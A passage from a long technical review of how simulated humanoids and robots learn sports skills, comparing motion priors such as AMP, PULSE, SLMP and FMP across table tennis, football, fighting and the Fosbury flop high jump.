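| FMP with ball information | 81% | 0.44 m | 14.5 |

These figures are averages over three training runs. Ordinary AMP made the agent move much more like a person, but the agent hardly ever hit the ball. Giving the classifier information about the ball made the agent both more successful and more human-like, so task and style need not conflict. FMP hit even more balls, though its movement was somewhat further from the recordings than AMP's.

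Cheng and colleagues' task-only player did much worse than the one in SMPLOlympics, probably largely because the rewards differ. The SMPLOlympics player earns points whenever its racket gets nearer to the ball, while Cheng and colleagues reward hitting only within about a tenth of a second of contact. Their task reward offers so little guidance that they needed another source, and they used the recordings.

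Another of their experiments shows that an agent's style depends on which body parts the reward covers. They trained humanoids to walk to a goal in styles such as a zombie's shuffle, and applied the style reward to the whole body, only the legs or only the upper body. Every version reached its goals. The upper body's distance from the recordings was 16.7 when the reward covered the whole body, but 735 when it covered only the legs. In the legs-only version, the legs still moved like a person's, while the arms and trunk moved in whatever way suited the task, as they do in an agent trained without human data.

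### Adding AMP to PULSE

PULSE and AMP can also be combined, so that the agent steers PULSE's decoder and earns AMP's style reward when the resulting movement resembles the clips. Luo and colleagues had video of people playing most of the ball sports, so AMP could reward the specialised movements that AMASS lacks.

| Measure | AMP | PULSE | PULSE with AMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table tennis, balls returned | 1.10 | 0.74 | 1.83 |
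| Table tennis, distance from target | 0.13 m | 0.19 m | 0.23 m |
| Tennis, balls returned | 3.95 | 2.48 | 2.62 |
| Tennis, distance from target | 5.30 m | 3.50 m | 3.64 m |
| Golf, trials in which the club hit the ball | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Golf, distance from target | 1.43 m | 1.29 m | 2.18 m |
| Penalty kicks scored | 0% | 76.6% | 27.5% |
| Free throws scored | 0% | 85.6% | 89.8% |

The combination helped most in table tennis, where the agent returned more than twice as many balls as it did with PULSE alone. With PULSE alone, the agent had moved like a person but played worse than the task-only agent, which returned 1.01 balls. Table tennis leaves very little time to react. Luo and colleagues suggest that PULSE supplied the basic motor skills for reacting quickly, while the video clips guided the agent towards a proper stroke.

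In penalty kicks, adding AMP cut the success rate from 76.6% to 27.5%. The football clips showed running and dribbling as well as kicking, and these were easier for the agent to learn. The classifier could not penalise them, because they were also human movements. When the agent did score, it was apparently about as accurate as before, with an average error of 27 centimetres compared with 25. This assumes that the average excludes misses, which seems likely for such small errors.

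Luo and colleagues conclude that the clips for AMP should contain only the movement the task needs, such as a single swing. This is sensible for a penalty kick, but someone has to cut the recordings by hand, and it would be awkward for a football match, in which a player has to run, dribble and kick.

In *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control*, Mo, Gu and colleagues (2026) automate the selection of motion clips. Their method uses the moments when the agent does better than expected to learn which kinds of movement suit which situation, then gives the matching clips more weight in the style reward. When the humanoid had to reach a target, for example, the method learned to give more weight to walking clips if the target was just ahead and to fast running clips if it was distant.

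To test how irrelevant clips affect scores, Mo and colleagues repeated the walking clips up to 100 times in the data for this task. Ordinary AMP's score fell by 11.5%, from 408 to 361, while the new method's fell by 2.8%, from 467 to 454. In a football dribbling task with the usual data, the new method scored 456, compared with 319 for AMP. They did not test penalty kicks or measure how natural the movement looked. Their method also can't supply a skill missing from the recordings, so it would have had no hurdling clips to favour for the SMPLOlympics hurdler.

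### Cleaning up movement from video

Clips of the right movement can still be of little use if they contain errors. Software that estimates a player's pose from video can make the body jitter or suddenly change speed. Luo and colleagues corrected this by having a simulated body imitate the estimated movement using PHC, a physics tracker that was an earlier version of the imitator behind PULSE.

They tested the effect of this step in table tennis:

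| Agent | Balls returned | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|
| PULSE | 0.74 | 0.19 m |
| PULSE with AMP, raw video movement | 0.91 | 0.18 m |
| PULSE with AMP, cleaned movement | 1.83 | 0.23 m |

Almost all of the improvement in returns came from cleaning the data. A plausible reason is that the classifier can recognise a raw clip by its jitter, which a simulated body can't reproduce because it can't change speed instantly. The agent therefore can't earn much style reward by improving its stroke, and it might even try to copy the errors.

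This is a small test in one sport, with a single score for each version. But it fits what happened in PULSE, whose imitator could learn the whole AMASS library only after sequences with sudden jumps or body parts passing through each other were removed. Motion capture data can contain physically impossible movements, especially when it comes from broadcast footage.

### Human movement still needs an easy start

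PULSE makes useful movements easier to find, but an agent may still need an easier version of the task first. Luo and colleagues trained PULSE with and without a curriculum in two events:

| Training | High jump, 1 m | High jump, 1.5 m | Hurdles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without curriculum | 100% | 0% | 0%, average distance 13.65 m |
| With curriculum | 100% | 100% | 100%, 17.76 s |

Without the curriculum, the high jumper could clear a 1-metre bar but never a 1.5-metre one. The hurdler got within 7 centimetres of the first hurdle on average and presumably ran into it. Luo and colleagues attribute both failures to local optima.

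Both versions used the same decoder and humanoid, so the skills needed to clear the bar were available in both. Similarly, a person who has never high-jumped can already run, jump and lean back, but still has to learn to combine these movements at the right moment.

### What a newer latent space changes

Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Spherical Latent Motion Prior for Physics-Based Simulated Humanoid Control* that AMP tends towards a few movements that earn a high style reward and neglects the rest of the recordings, a problem known as mode collapse. Peng and colleagues had acknowledged this weakness themselves. Tan and colleagues also argue that methods like PULSE lose detail when they compress movement into a code, and that large regions of the possible codes produce no sensible movement.

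Their alternative, published in March 2026 and called SLMP, also trains an imitator and distils it into a decoder. The difference is that each code is a point on the surface of a sphere in 64 dimensions. A sphere has no remote outer regions, so a policy can't wander off into them. But restricting codes to a sphere doesn't make every point on it useful, so Tan and colleagues also train the decoder on random codes. At each step, they pick a random point and reduce

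w₁ × w₂ × (command from the random code − imitator's command)²

The weight w₁ is e^(−0.1d), where d is the distance between the random code and the correct one. It is meant to make nearby codes produce similar movements. The weight w₂ grows when a classifier scores the random code's command as unlike the imitator's, so the worst commands get the strongest correction.

The distance weight is surprisingly weak, because two points on the sphere are at most 2 apart and w₁ therefore never falls below 0.82. Almost every random code, wherever it lies on the sphere, is pulled towards what the imitator is doing at that moment. This probably helps make random codes safe, but it is less clear how it keeps different regions distinct. The team shows that they remain distinct in some states. From a fighting stance, different codes lead to jabs, crosses and evasive steps, but midway through a flying kick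 nearly all lead to similar landings.

To test the method, Tan and colleagues assembled about two hours of movement by recording an experienced kickboxer and adding a few minutes of boxing from AMASS. They then controlled the humanoid with random codes and counted how often it was still standing after 10 seconds.

| Type of code | Recorded clips followed | Still standing after 10 s |
|---|---|---|
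| Compressed code, as in PULSE | 99.8% | 10.2% |
| Sphere without the extra training | 100% | 0.1% |
| SLMP | 100% | 99.8% |

Compression loses little detail by this measure, since the PULSE-style code could follow nearly every clip. The difference in stability is very large, and the result for the plain sphere shows that it comes from the extra training. But a sports agent doesn't choose its codes at random for long. PULSE starts each choice from the prior's prediction and then learns which codes work, and its track and field agents succeeded in every trial. A safer set of codes should matter most early in training, or when the task reward gives little guidance.

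Tan and colleagues tried the second case in a fight between two humanoids. A fighter earns points for a hit in proportion to its force and loses points for being hit. It also gains 50 points for knocking its opponent down and loses 50 for being knocked down. Unlike the fencers in SMPLOlympics, it therefore has a direct reason to defend itself. The reward has no terms for style, facing the opponent or moving closer.

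The team compared this simple reward with two more elaborate ones, using SLMP's decoder each time. With extra points for facing and approaching the opponent, the fighters stood close together and struck few coherent blows. Adding AMP's style reward as well made them look more realistic, but they kept repeating the same punches. With the simple reward, they used a mixture of strikes, footwork and counterattacks. If the decoder already provides human movement, a style reward may only narrow the agent's choices.

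Human movement does not stop an agent from exploiting the score, so the simple reward still needed some rules. An attempt ends if the fighters' hips stay within 30 centimetres of each other for more than a second, or if a fist or foot stays that close to the opponent's head or trunk for as long. Tan and colleagues added the second rule to prevent "reward farming", in which a fighter keeps collecting points for contact without really fighting.

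The evidence for better fighting is also limited. Tan and colleagues judged the styles by eye, reported no scores for the fights, and did not try SLMP on jumping, throwing or ball sports. SLMP's fighters also had two hours of kickboxing data, while the PULSE long jumper's library contained no long jumps. Other researchers continue to build on AMP. *Learning Martial Arts Motion Skills for Animating Opponents in VR Sparring Games* (2026), for instance, combines a classifier with a latent set of skills to train virtual opponents to strike and evade.

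## Can an agent rediscover the Fosbury flop?

Two simulated high jumpers have learned to cross the bar on their backs, as in the Fosbury flop, without a recording of anyone doing it. Yin and colleagues trained one, and the other is the PULSE agent in SMPLOlympics. Both learned from other kinds of human movement, so it is unclear how much of the technique they found for themselves.

### Why the flop works

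In the Fosbury flop, an athlete runs up along a curve, takes off from one foot and turns in the air to cross the bar face up. The head and shoulders go over first, then the arched back, then the legs. The athlete lands on the neck and back.

After take-off, an athlete can't change the path of their centre of mass, but they can rearrange their body around it. Dapena (2002) explains in *The Evolution of High Jumping Technique* that lowering some parts of the body lets other parts go higher. When a flopper's hips are over the bar, the head and shoulders have already dropped on the far side and the lower legs still hang on the near side, so the hips are higher than they would be if the body were straight.

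A rough calculation shows the size of the effect. If a thin, uniform rod bends into part of a circle with radius R, its centre of mass lies below the top of the arch by

R × (1 − sin a / a)

where a is half the angle of the bend, in radians. A rod 1.9 metres long, bent through 90 degrees, has a radius of 1.21 metres, so its centre of mass is about 12 centimetres below the top. An athlete's trunk is perhaps 22 centimetres thick, which puts its midline at least 11 centimetres above the bar. The centre of mass would then be almost level with the bar, and a deeper arch would bring it below.

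The physiologist A.V. Hill saw this possibility in 1925, four decades before the flop. *A.V. Hill, athletic records and the birth of exercise physiology* (Burnley, Vanhatalo and colleagues, 2025) quotes his comparison with a rope running over a pulley, where every part of the rope passes over the top but its centre of mass can stay below.

Popular accounts of the flop often mention that the jumper's centre of mass can pass under the bar, but elite jumpers don't usually seem to manage it. Nicholson and colleagues found that in the successful jumps they measured at the 2018 world indoor final, the centre of mass peaked at 2.33 metres on average, while the bars averaged 2.25 metres. The pelvis reached 2.47 metres. *Biomechanical analysis of the high jump* reports that in another world championship final, the centre of mass peaked at 2.32 metres and the average result was 2.27 metres. Some of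 these athletes may have cleared the bar with room to spare, so the gap could be smaller at the limit of their ability.

### How athletes found it

According to Dapena, several jumpers independently invented the technique in the mid-1960s, when foam landing mats made it safer to land on the back. Two of them were Debbie Brill of Canada and Dick Fosbury of the United States. Fosbury used it to win the 1968 Olympic high jump on live television.

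Dapena writes that practically every high jumper in the world tried the flop the next day, and most failed. The standard technique at the time was the straddle, in which the jumper crosses the bar face down. Straddlers swing both arms and a straight leg hard at take-off, which turns the body the opposite way from what a flop needs. Jumpers who kept this habit couldn't get onto their backs, while those who already swung a bent leg adapted easily. An agent can get trapped in a local optimum in much the same way, because a skill that works well in one technique gets in the way of another.

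The flop is not clearly the best technique for everyone. Its bar clearance is about 5 to 7 centimetres better than the best straddle's, but its weaker arm and leg swings leave the centre of mass lower at take-off by a similar amount. Floppers make up for this with a faster run-up. World Athletics describes the flop as almost the only technique that elite jumpers now use, but Dapena concludes that some athletes would jump higher with the straddle, and that the straddle disappeared because the flop is much easier to learn. An agent that settled on a straddle may therefore have found the best technique for its body.

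### A search over take-offs

Yin and colleagues wanted to find as many ways to high-jump as possible without showing the agent any examples. They reasoned that a jump depends largely on how the body is moving at take-off, so they searched for different take-offs and trained an agent to jump from each one.

The run-up comes from a single recording of a person sprinting along a curve. One controller learns to imitate this sprint while reaching a chosen take-off state, meaning the position and motion of the body midway through the last foot contact. The search varies four features of that state:

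- the angle at which the jumper approaches the bar
- the speed of the body along one horizontal direction
- the rate at which it rotates about each of two horizontal axes, which counts as two features.

Changing the approach angle requires no extra training, because the researchers rotate the bar around the jumper. They fix the jumper's rotation about the vertical axis at 3 radians per second, the value in the recorded sprint, and keep the other details of the take-off close to the recording.

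Training a jumper from one take-off state took about six hours, so the team could not try thousands of them. Instead, it used a statistical model to predict which technique a new take-off would produce and how uncertain that prediction was. The model represents each technique by one number, f, the angle between straight up and the direction the body faces as the jumper crosses the bar. This angle mainly separates face-up jumps from face-down ones.

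The search alternates between two ways of choosing. For three trials it picks the take-offs whose outcomes are most uncertain. For the next three it picks the take-off x with the largest expected value of

min |f(x) − fᵢ|

where the fᵢ are the angles of the jumps found so far. If earlier jumps crossed at 30 and 150 degrees, for example, a take-off likely to produce 90 degrees scores 60, while one likely to produce 40 degrees scores only 10. The search therefore favours jumps that look new, whether or not they go higher.

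### Learning the jump

At take-off, a second controller takes over. It has no recorded jump to imitate, but it has a pose model, a neural network trained on about 20,000 human poses from two motion capture collections. The poses come from activities such as walking, running, breakdancing, cartwheels, flips and martial arts, but not from high jumps. The network compresses each pose into 13 numbers and can turn any 13 numbers into a pose.

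The controller chooses those 13 numbers, along with an adjustment, or offset, for each joint. The position that the joints try to reach is

pose from the 13 numbers + offsets

The offsets are necessary because a joint needs a target well beyond its current position to push hard against the ground. But they also let the body leave the range of human poses, so large ones reduce a naturalness score:

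naturalness = 1 − min(1, (average offset / limit)²)

A jump that uses half the allowed offset keeps 75% of its reward, and one that reaches the limit gets nothing. The full reward multiplies this score by the task score, so unlike AMP agents, the jumper can't earn anything by holding a natural pose on the ground.

The jumper receives this reward only once, at the end of the jump. Yin and colleagues note that a more frequent reward for lifting the centre of mass would encourage jumping on the spot. It would also be a poor guide to the flop, because the centre of mass may pass under the bar.

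Because the reward is so rare, the jumper needs an easy start. The bar begins at 50 centimetres and rises by 1 centimetre each time the jumper has earned enough reward. At first the controller chooses a new pose only 10 times per second, so it has fewer decisions to get right. The rate rises to 30 times per second by the time the bar reaches a metre, while the limit on offsets becomes stricter.

### Eight techniques

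In its first ten trials, the search found six different techniques, including the flop. The other four trials failed or repeated a technique. Yin and colleagues then ran a second stage that started from the successful take-offs and multiplied the reward by a bonus for crossing the bar in a new position. This added two techniques.

| Technique | How the body crosses the bar | Best height | Stage |
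|---|---|---|---|
| Fosbury flop | Face up, head first | 200 cm | First |
| Western roll, sideways | On its side | 195 cm | Second |
| Straddle | Face down | 190 cm | First |
| Front kick | Not a standard technique | 180 cm | First |
| Western roll, facing up | Face up | 160 cm | First |
| Scissor kick | Upright, one leg after the other | 150 cm | Second |
| Side dive | Not a standard technique | 130 cm | First |
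| Side jump | Not a standard technique | 110 cm | First |

Ranked by height cleared, the standard techniques roughly follow the history of the sport, in which jumpers moved from the scissors to the Western roll, the straddle and then the flop. The reward did not favour the later techniques. However, the differences between the best techniques are small, and another part of the paper lists the straddle's best height as 195 centimetres. The training range also ended at 200 centimetres, so the flop may not have reached its limit.

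The jumpers could clear these heights, but not reliably. The videos mostly show the controllers without the random variation used in training. With that variation, many attempts at the greatest heights failed.

The simulated athlete is also shorter than an elite jumper. It is 170 centimetres tall and cleared a bar 30 centimetres above its own height. Javier Sotomayor, who is 193 centimetres tall, cleared 52 centimetres above his when he set the world record of 245 centimetres. Yin and colleagues list several simplifications that limit their jumper, including rigid boxes for feet.

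Ten take-offs chosen at random, tested to check that the search was useful, produced only three techniques: the straddle, the side jump and something similar to a scissor kick. So the run-up recording and the pose model don't lead to a flop from every take-off. But the comparison had only ten trials on each side, and a longer random search might have found a flop.

The method also worked for jumping over a box 50 centimetres high and up to 250 centimetres wide, where it again produced eight techniques. When the researchers reduced the box's height to zero, making the task a long jump, one of the resulting techniques resembled the one athletes use. The medium-speed run-up limited the distance.

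### Changing the body

Yin and colleagues next altered the jumper's body and retrained it from the flop's take-off state:

| Body | Technique | Best height |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Flop | 200 cm |
| Take-off leg at 60% of normal strength | Flop | 160 cm |
| Spine that can't arch backwards | Flop | 150 cm |
| Take-off knee held rigid | Scissor kick | 130 cm |

The jumper with the rigid knee switched to a scissor kick, although it started from a take-off that had suited the flop. So the take-off strongly influences the technique but doesn't fully determine it.

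Stiffening the spine lowered the jump by 50 centimetres, far more than the 12 centimetres or so that an arch adds in the rod calculation. A flexible spine may also help at take-off, or the retrained jumper may have settled on a poor solution. The search for a good take-off was not repeated for any of the altered bodies, so they might all have jumped higher if it had been.

Removing the pose model was the most informative change. From the take-offs for the flop and the straddle, the jumper could still clear the bar, but in less natural poses, even though its leg strength was human-like. Yin and colleagues don't report how high it jumped without the pose model, so it's unclear whether the unnatural poses helped or hurt performance.

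The pose model makes each position more human but has no information about which position should follow which, so the jumper had to learn the flop's sequence and timing on its own. The naturalness score measures style only indirectly. Above about 1.4 metres, the jumpers' scores fell because they needed larger offsets to jump higher, but the researchers thought the jumps looked just as natural.

### The flop in SMPLOlympics

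The PULSE agent's flop surprised Luo and colleagues. Their reward contained nothing about this technique, and the AMASS recordings included no high jumps. The team thinks the agent probably drew on breakdancing skills. This is plausible, since breakdancers often bend backwards and move on their backs, but the team didn't test it by retraining PULSE without the breakdancing clips.

Unlike Yin and colleagues' jumper, this agent had to learn its own run-up and take-off. It also received frequent rewards for height, the kind of guidance Yin and colleagues had avoided. It earned these rewards only near the bar, which it then had to pass, and this is probably why it didn't end up jumping on the spot.

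The height reward may have slightly encouraged an arched back. It probably measures the height of the pelvis, which in an elite flopper peaks about 14 centimetres above the centre of mass. Over six decisions near the bar, an extra 14 centimetres would earn about 0.8 points, on top of the 12 or so the agent would collect for height anyway. The incentive is small, but it favours lifting the hips rather than any other part of the body.

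The bar also gave the agent a reason to change position. In trials with the bar at 1.5 metres, the agent reached 1.98 metres. If that is the height of the pelvis, the feet of an upright body would be only about 1.03 metres off the ground, too low to clear the bar. The agent would have had to raise its legs or lie flat, but it could have done so with a scissor kick or a straddle instead of a flop.

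The task-only agent had no such problem, since it could jump two metres higher than necessary and clear the same bar easily in almost any position. It therefore had little use for the flop, which is valuable to athletes because they have reached the limit of their strength and a few centimetres can decide a competition.

The evidence for PULSE's flop is a picture and a video. Luo and colleagues did not measure the angle of the body over the bar or say whether the agent curved its run-up or took off from one foot. "Fosbury flop" may therefore describe only the agent's position in the air.

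### What people supplied

Neither agent started from nothing, and they received different kinds of help:

| | Yin and colleagues | PULSE |
|---|---|---|
| Run-up | Imitated from one recorded sprint | Learned for the task |
| Take-off | Found by a search over four features | Learned for the task |
| Human data for the jump | 20,000 separate poses | About 40 hours of movement |
| Recorded high jumps | None | None |
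| Reward | A completed jump in natural poses | Progress, and height near the bar |

Yin and colleagues' jumper had less information about how people move through the air, but its run-up gave it an advantage. A curved approach is one feature that distinguishes the flop from the straddle. According to Dapena, the curve lets the athlete lower the body without bending the knees much, and makes the athlete lean away from the bar as the take-off foot lands. The athlete can then start rotating over the bar without leaning into it too early. The recorded sprint also ended with a small jump. Yin and colleagues found that this jump carried over into the take-off states and helped the jumper move upwards.

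The run-up probably ruled out some techniques as well. The search never found the old hurdle style, in which the jumper runs straight at the bar and steps over it, and the researchers suspect the curved sprint was the reason. But the same sprint led to a straddle, which athletes perform from a straight run-up, so the run-up didn't determine the technique.

The researchers' knowledge of the sport also influenced the search. They knew that high jumpers differ in which way they face as they cross the bar, so they chose to vary this. A search for both face-up and face-down jumps has a good chance of finding something like a flop. But the search had no instruction to make the face-up jump the highest, so the flop's first place in the table is better evidence of discovery than the fact that it was found at all.

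The agents rediscovered the flop if "rediscover" means finding a technique that was missing from the examples. In both studies, the human data narrowed the choice to movements or poses that people already make, and the agent found the flop among them, so the results don't show that a reward for clearing the bar is enough to produce a flop. Fosbury and Brill also built on existing skills, since they could already run and jump.

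A stronger test would train a simulated body with human strength using only the task reward, a rule requiring takeoff from one foot, and a gradually rising bar. It would then measure the body's position over the bar across many training runs. The simulated H1 in *HumanoidOlympics* comes closest to this test, but the project page doesn't describe its technique.

It is also unclear whether an agent could find a better technique than the flop. Yin and colleagues say that finding one would be exciting, but that none may exist. Their search couldn't settle the question because it varied only four features of the take-off and penalised poses outside the human range.

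An agent could, however, find a technique before athletes were able to use it. Without a foam mat, an athlete who tried the flop would have risked breaking their neck. The simulated jumper lands on a rigid block but loses only some reward for a dangerous landing, so it could have learned the flop anyway.

### A more recent jumping robot

Some later work improves a recorded jump instead of searching for a new one. In *Contact-UAN* (2026), a controller for the Unitree G1 robot first learns to imitate a four-second recording of a person jumping from a standing position. The researchers then add a reward at take-off for the height the robot's centre of mass should reach:

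5 × v² / (2g)

where v is the upward speed at take-off. An expected rise of 30 centimetres therefore earns 1.5 points. During this second stage, the researchers stop ending attempts when the robot departs too far from the recording and end them only for falls. This lets the robot jump higher than the person did, while the imitation reward keeps its full weight and preserves the general form of the jump.

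This task has no bar, so jumping high on the spot is what the researchers want. The robot can jump higher than the recorded jump, but the imitation reward discourages it from changing technique.

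## Do agents that kick and play racket sports still need human examples?

Robots can now learn to return table tennis balls without recordings of people if the reward guides them closely. But agents trained without recordings usually move less naturally, and some never learn an entire skill, such as dribbling a football or hitting a forehand.

### Two simulated forerunners

Liu, Lever and colleagues trained DeepMind's simulated football players in three stages, described in *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (2021 preprint; *Science Robotics*, 2022). They started with about an hour and 45 minutes of motion capture of people acting out football scenes, cut it into clips of four to eight seconds, and trained a separate controller to imitate each clip. They then distilled these controllers into a single network that turns 60 control variables into commands for the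 humanoid's 56 joint motions, much as PULSE's decoder later did. The recordings did not track the ball, so the players still had to learn how to use it.

In the second stage, the agents practised four drills: following a moving target, dribbling, shooting, and kicking the ball to a distant point. Each drill had its own reward. In the shooting drill, for example, success meant that the ball reached the goal within three touches, but agents also earned points for moving towards the ball.

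In the final stage, teams of two played 45-second matches. Training rewarded goals and discouraged players from straying too far from the skills they had learned in the drills. At first the players acted individually, but later they also passed, defended and moved into space. They learned to play football through practice, building on basic movements learned from human data.

In *Strategy and Skill Learning for Physics-based Table Tennis Animation*, Wang, Hodgins and Won (2024) used human data more specifically, sorting motion capture of a table tennis player into five strokes: forehand drive, push and smash, and backhand drive and push. A separate network learned to imitate each stroke, and another learned to blend them so that the agent could switch strokes between balls. The reward for hitting the ball resembled the one in SMPLOlympics, with an added style reward.

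The researchers used the separate networks to counter mode collapse, in which an agent uses only a few of the recorded movements. When they requested a particular stroke, the new method played the right one 76% of the time, compared with 38% and 47% for two earlier methods. The new method returned an average of 10.93 balls in a row, or 6.28 when the balls followed faster paths taken from a match between high-ranking players.

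The agent also picked up the recorded player's habit of making large arm movements. Wang and colleagues point out that smaller movements would save energy in a match and make shots harder to anticipate, so copying a person can also mean copying a weakness in technique. All the methods they compared used human data, so the study doesn't test whether an agent could learn to play without it.

### PACE: table tennis without recordings

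A physical robot has limited motors, can fall over and wears out. A movement that works in simulation may also fail on the robot because the simulation is slightly wrong. In *PACE*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025) nevertheless trained a robot to play table tennis without human motion data. Their Booster T1 is 1.2 metres tall, weighs 30 kilograms and has four joints in each arm. A printed tube holding a paddle replaces one forearm.

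A reward for hits and valid returns alone did not produce a working player. Hu and colleagues therefore used a physics calculation to predict the highest point the ball would reach after its bounce. Until the ball is almost there, the agent loses points for

- the distance from the paddle to that point
- the distance from the robot's body to a position within reach of that point
- any difference between the body's velocity and a suggested velocity, which is higher when the body has further to go.

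When the agent hits the ball, the simulator predicts where it will land and how high it will cross the net. The agent gets a reward for both immediately, without waiting for the ball to land.

So this is not a task-only agent in the strict sense, because its reward also covers where to stand and when to move. The researchers built a posture into the controls as well. The target for the joints is

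standing pose + scale × action

where the standing pose has the right hand raised. An untrained agent therefore begins with small movements around a sensible stance, which gives it some of the help that other agents get from recordings.

In simulation, the agent hit 97.6% of 88,016 mixed serves and made a valid return on 94.1%. The task-only player in SMPLOlympics often missed its second ball. The tests are too different to compare directly, but the first result shows that an agent can learn reliable returns without copying a person.

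The physical robot hit 29 of 31 balls from a serving machine and returned 19, or 61%. With so few balls, its true return rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 76%. Hu and colleagues partly blame the ankles, which work differently in the simulator, because a small ankle error moves the paddle a long way.

When the researchers replaced the landing prediction in the reward with a simple reward for success, the agent never learned to send the ball in the right direction at the right speed. When they removed a small network that predicts the ball's path, the agent could still reach the ball but made almost no valid returns.

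PACE is the clearest evidence that agents can learn a racket sport without human data, but it covers only a small part of table tennis. All the serves came to the forehand side, and the robot played only forehands. Hu and colleagues suggest adding human demonstrations and a more flexible arm so that it can learn backhands. They describe coordinated footwork, with some strokes using mainly the arm and others the whole trunk, but they did not measure how humanlike these movements were.

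Besides PACE, Cheng and colleagues list two robots that learned badminton without motion data, one of them humanoid. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Humanoid Badminton* that the humanoid has played rallies with people, though over a fairly small area and with a limited variety of strokes.

### Winning games with an unknown amount of imitation

A year after PACE, in October 2026, Dong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *From Hitter to Player*, reported a Unitree G1 that plays full games of table tennis. Its training reward is

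task + strike + body + safety + λ(n) × AMP

The task terms reward legal returns that land near a chosen target, and the strike terms reward good contact with the ball. The body terms concern posture and recovery after a stroke, and the safety terms concern abrupt commands, joint limits and collisions. The last term is AMP's style reward. Its weight, λ, changes on a schedule set by the number of training updates, n.

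Like the winning table tennis entry in *MyoChallenge 2025*, the robot also has a planner that calculates where, how fast and at what angle the paddle should meet the ball. The learned network then moves the body to carry out the plan.

In simulation, 99.2% of returns landed legally, and 94.3% of those came within 30 centimetres of their target. The physical robot beat one recreational player three times, by 11–4, 11–6 and 11–9. Dong and colleagues do not name the recordings used for the AMP term or report a version trained without it, so readers cannot tell how much the robot's play depends on human examples.

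The robot, however, learned its tactics from the results of its play. After training the strokes, the researchers froze them and trained a second network to choose one of nine landing areas for each shot. This network earned 1 point for winning a rally and lost 1 for losing it. It also received small bonuses for legal returns and, early in training, for hitting the chosen area. The reward had no term for making the opponent run.

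The agent still learned to aim away from the opponent and away from its own previous target. In simulation, it won 73% of points against a player that had the same strokes but always aimed for the area furthest from its opponent. An agent rewarded only for the result is much less likely to behave strangely when it chooses among nine sensible options than when it controls every joint.

### How the Flow-Matching Motion Prior corrects a movement

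The Flow-Matching Motion Prior (FMP), which Cheng and colleagues published in November 2026, rewards an agent for resembling a corrected version of its own latest movement. The correction starts from a mixture of that movement and noise:

blend = τ × agent's movement + (1 − τ) × noise

For tennis, τ is 0.4. This hides small faults such as jitter but leaves the general form of the movement.

FMP's generative model then removes the noise in four steps, taking the incoming ball into account. The result is the reference, the movement that the agent should match. The agent earns

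style reward = e^(−8 × error / typical error)

where error is the average squared difference between its movement and the reference, and typical error is an average measured early in training. An agent whose error is a tenth of the typical one earns 0.45 points, while an agent with the typical error earns almost nothing.

AMP scores a movement, but FMP also produces an example of a better one that researchers can inspect. They don't have to find a suitable recording and line it up with the ball, as they would if the agent imitated fixed clips. The example affects only the reward, so the finished agent needs neither the example nor the model.

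Cheng and colleagues tested the corrections by giving the model movements they had deliberately spoiled. The model removed random jitter almost completely. Its corrected versions of exaggerated and falling movements ended up further from the human data, but they were still natural and close to the originals.

Choosing τ involves a trade-off, because the reference follows the situation when there is more noise and whatever the agent is already doing when there is less. In one test, the researchers requested forehands and backhands equally often and measured how unevenly the agents played them, on a scale from 0 (both equally well) to 1 (only one of them). The imbalance rose from 0.24 at τ = 0.2 to 0.73 at τ = 0.8, mostly because agents settled on the forehand. Even at the chosen setting of 0.4, one of three training runs produced an agent that played almost only forehands.

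Human data helped only in some forms. Without information about the incoming ball, FMP hit 7% of balls instead of its usual 81%, about as few as the task-only player. The task-only player also began each attempt in a pose generated from human data, so a human-like starting position was not enough to teach it a proper stroke.

PACE and FMP therefore seem to solve the same problem in different ways. PACE's reward guides the agent throughout the ball's flight. Cheng and colleagues' tennis reward comes almost entirely around contact, so the human data has to guide the preparation. The team's box-carrying task has a more informative reward, and there the task-only agent was less helpless, placing 43% of boxes correctly compared with 83% with FMP. (The task-only result varied widely between training runs.)

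Cheng and colleagues also ran the tennis agent on a physical G1 robot, using external cameras to track the robot and the ball. The robot played forehands and backhands and moved its feet between shots. They do not report how many balls it returned.

### Removing the human data in football

*Playing Soccer Like Humans Do* (Shao, Wang et al., 2026) trained a G1 to move around, kick, dribble and trap a ball. Its system, SoccerBot, learned from about 2.5 hours of football recordings. The researchers had removed any movements that a simulated G1 could not follow within its motors' torque limits. Like PULSE, SoccerBot controls the body through a decoder trained on the recordings.

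SoccerBot was compared with AMP and with an agent trained using PPO and the same task rewards but no human data. Each agent made 2,500 simulated attempts at each skill. In the last two columns, a lower number means the agent moved more like the people in the recordings.

| Agent | Kicking | Trapping | Dribbling | Distance from training recordings | Distance from other recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
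| No human data | 94.0% | 94.6% | 0% | 0.328 | 0.575 |
| AMP | 87.5% | 23.1% | 46.4% | 0.170 | 0.308 |
| SoccerBot | 97.0% | 83.1% | 89.9% | 0.226 | 0.554 |

Without human data, the agent kicked nearly as well as SoccerBot and trapped the ball better. SoccerBot tended to block fast passes with an outstretched leg, so the ball bounced too far away.

Shao and colleagues' agent kicked successfully, whereas the task-only agent in SMPLOlympics never scored a penalty. A likely reason is that Shao and colleagues' reward gives much better guidance before contact. It has separate terms for getting behind the ball, bringing a foot close to it and approaching it, while SMPLOlympics mainly rewarded the agent for moving its pelvis nearer to the ball.

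Dribbling failed completely without human data. The ball's speed was off by almost 100%, which suggests that it hardly moved. The reward might have encouraged this. It gives up to 8 points for moving the ball at the right velocity and up to 2 for keeping it 40 centimetres in front of the body, and an agent could collect some of those 2 points by standing behind a stationary ball. Shao and colleagues do not investigate the cause, but SoccerBot learned to dribble with the same reward.

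Human data affected style less than one might expect. SoccerBot moved clearly more like its training recordings than the agent without human data did, but only slightly more like recordings that none of the agents had learned from. A version of SoccerBot that kept the decoder but not the prediction of likely movements scored 0.582 on those recordings, slightly worse than the agent with no human data. AMP was the most human-like but failed at most traps and dribbles.

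The researchers tested SoccerBot's kicks on the physical robot with near, more distant and moving balls, and with targets well to the side. Between 70% and 95% of kicks went in the right direction, depending on the condition. But the ball's speed differed from the requested speed by 47% on average, compared with 8% in simulation, perhaps because a real ball is soft and the simulated one is rigid.

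### Removing the human data in badminton

Cui and colleagues give a clearer example of human data changing the movement more than the score. They started with about 30 minutes of badminton video and reconstructed the players' movements for a simulated G1. For variety, they trained the robot to adapt each recorded stroke to many racket positions, speeds and angles. They then trained a second network to choose among these strokes, at first to make successful returns and later also to use the strokes naturally.

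The table shows the percentage of all serves that each simulated agent returned with each type of stroke.

| Agent | All returns | Forehand | Backhand | Jumping |
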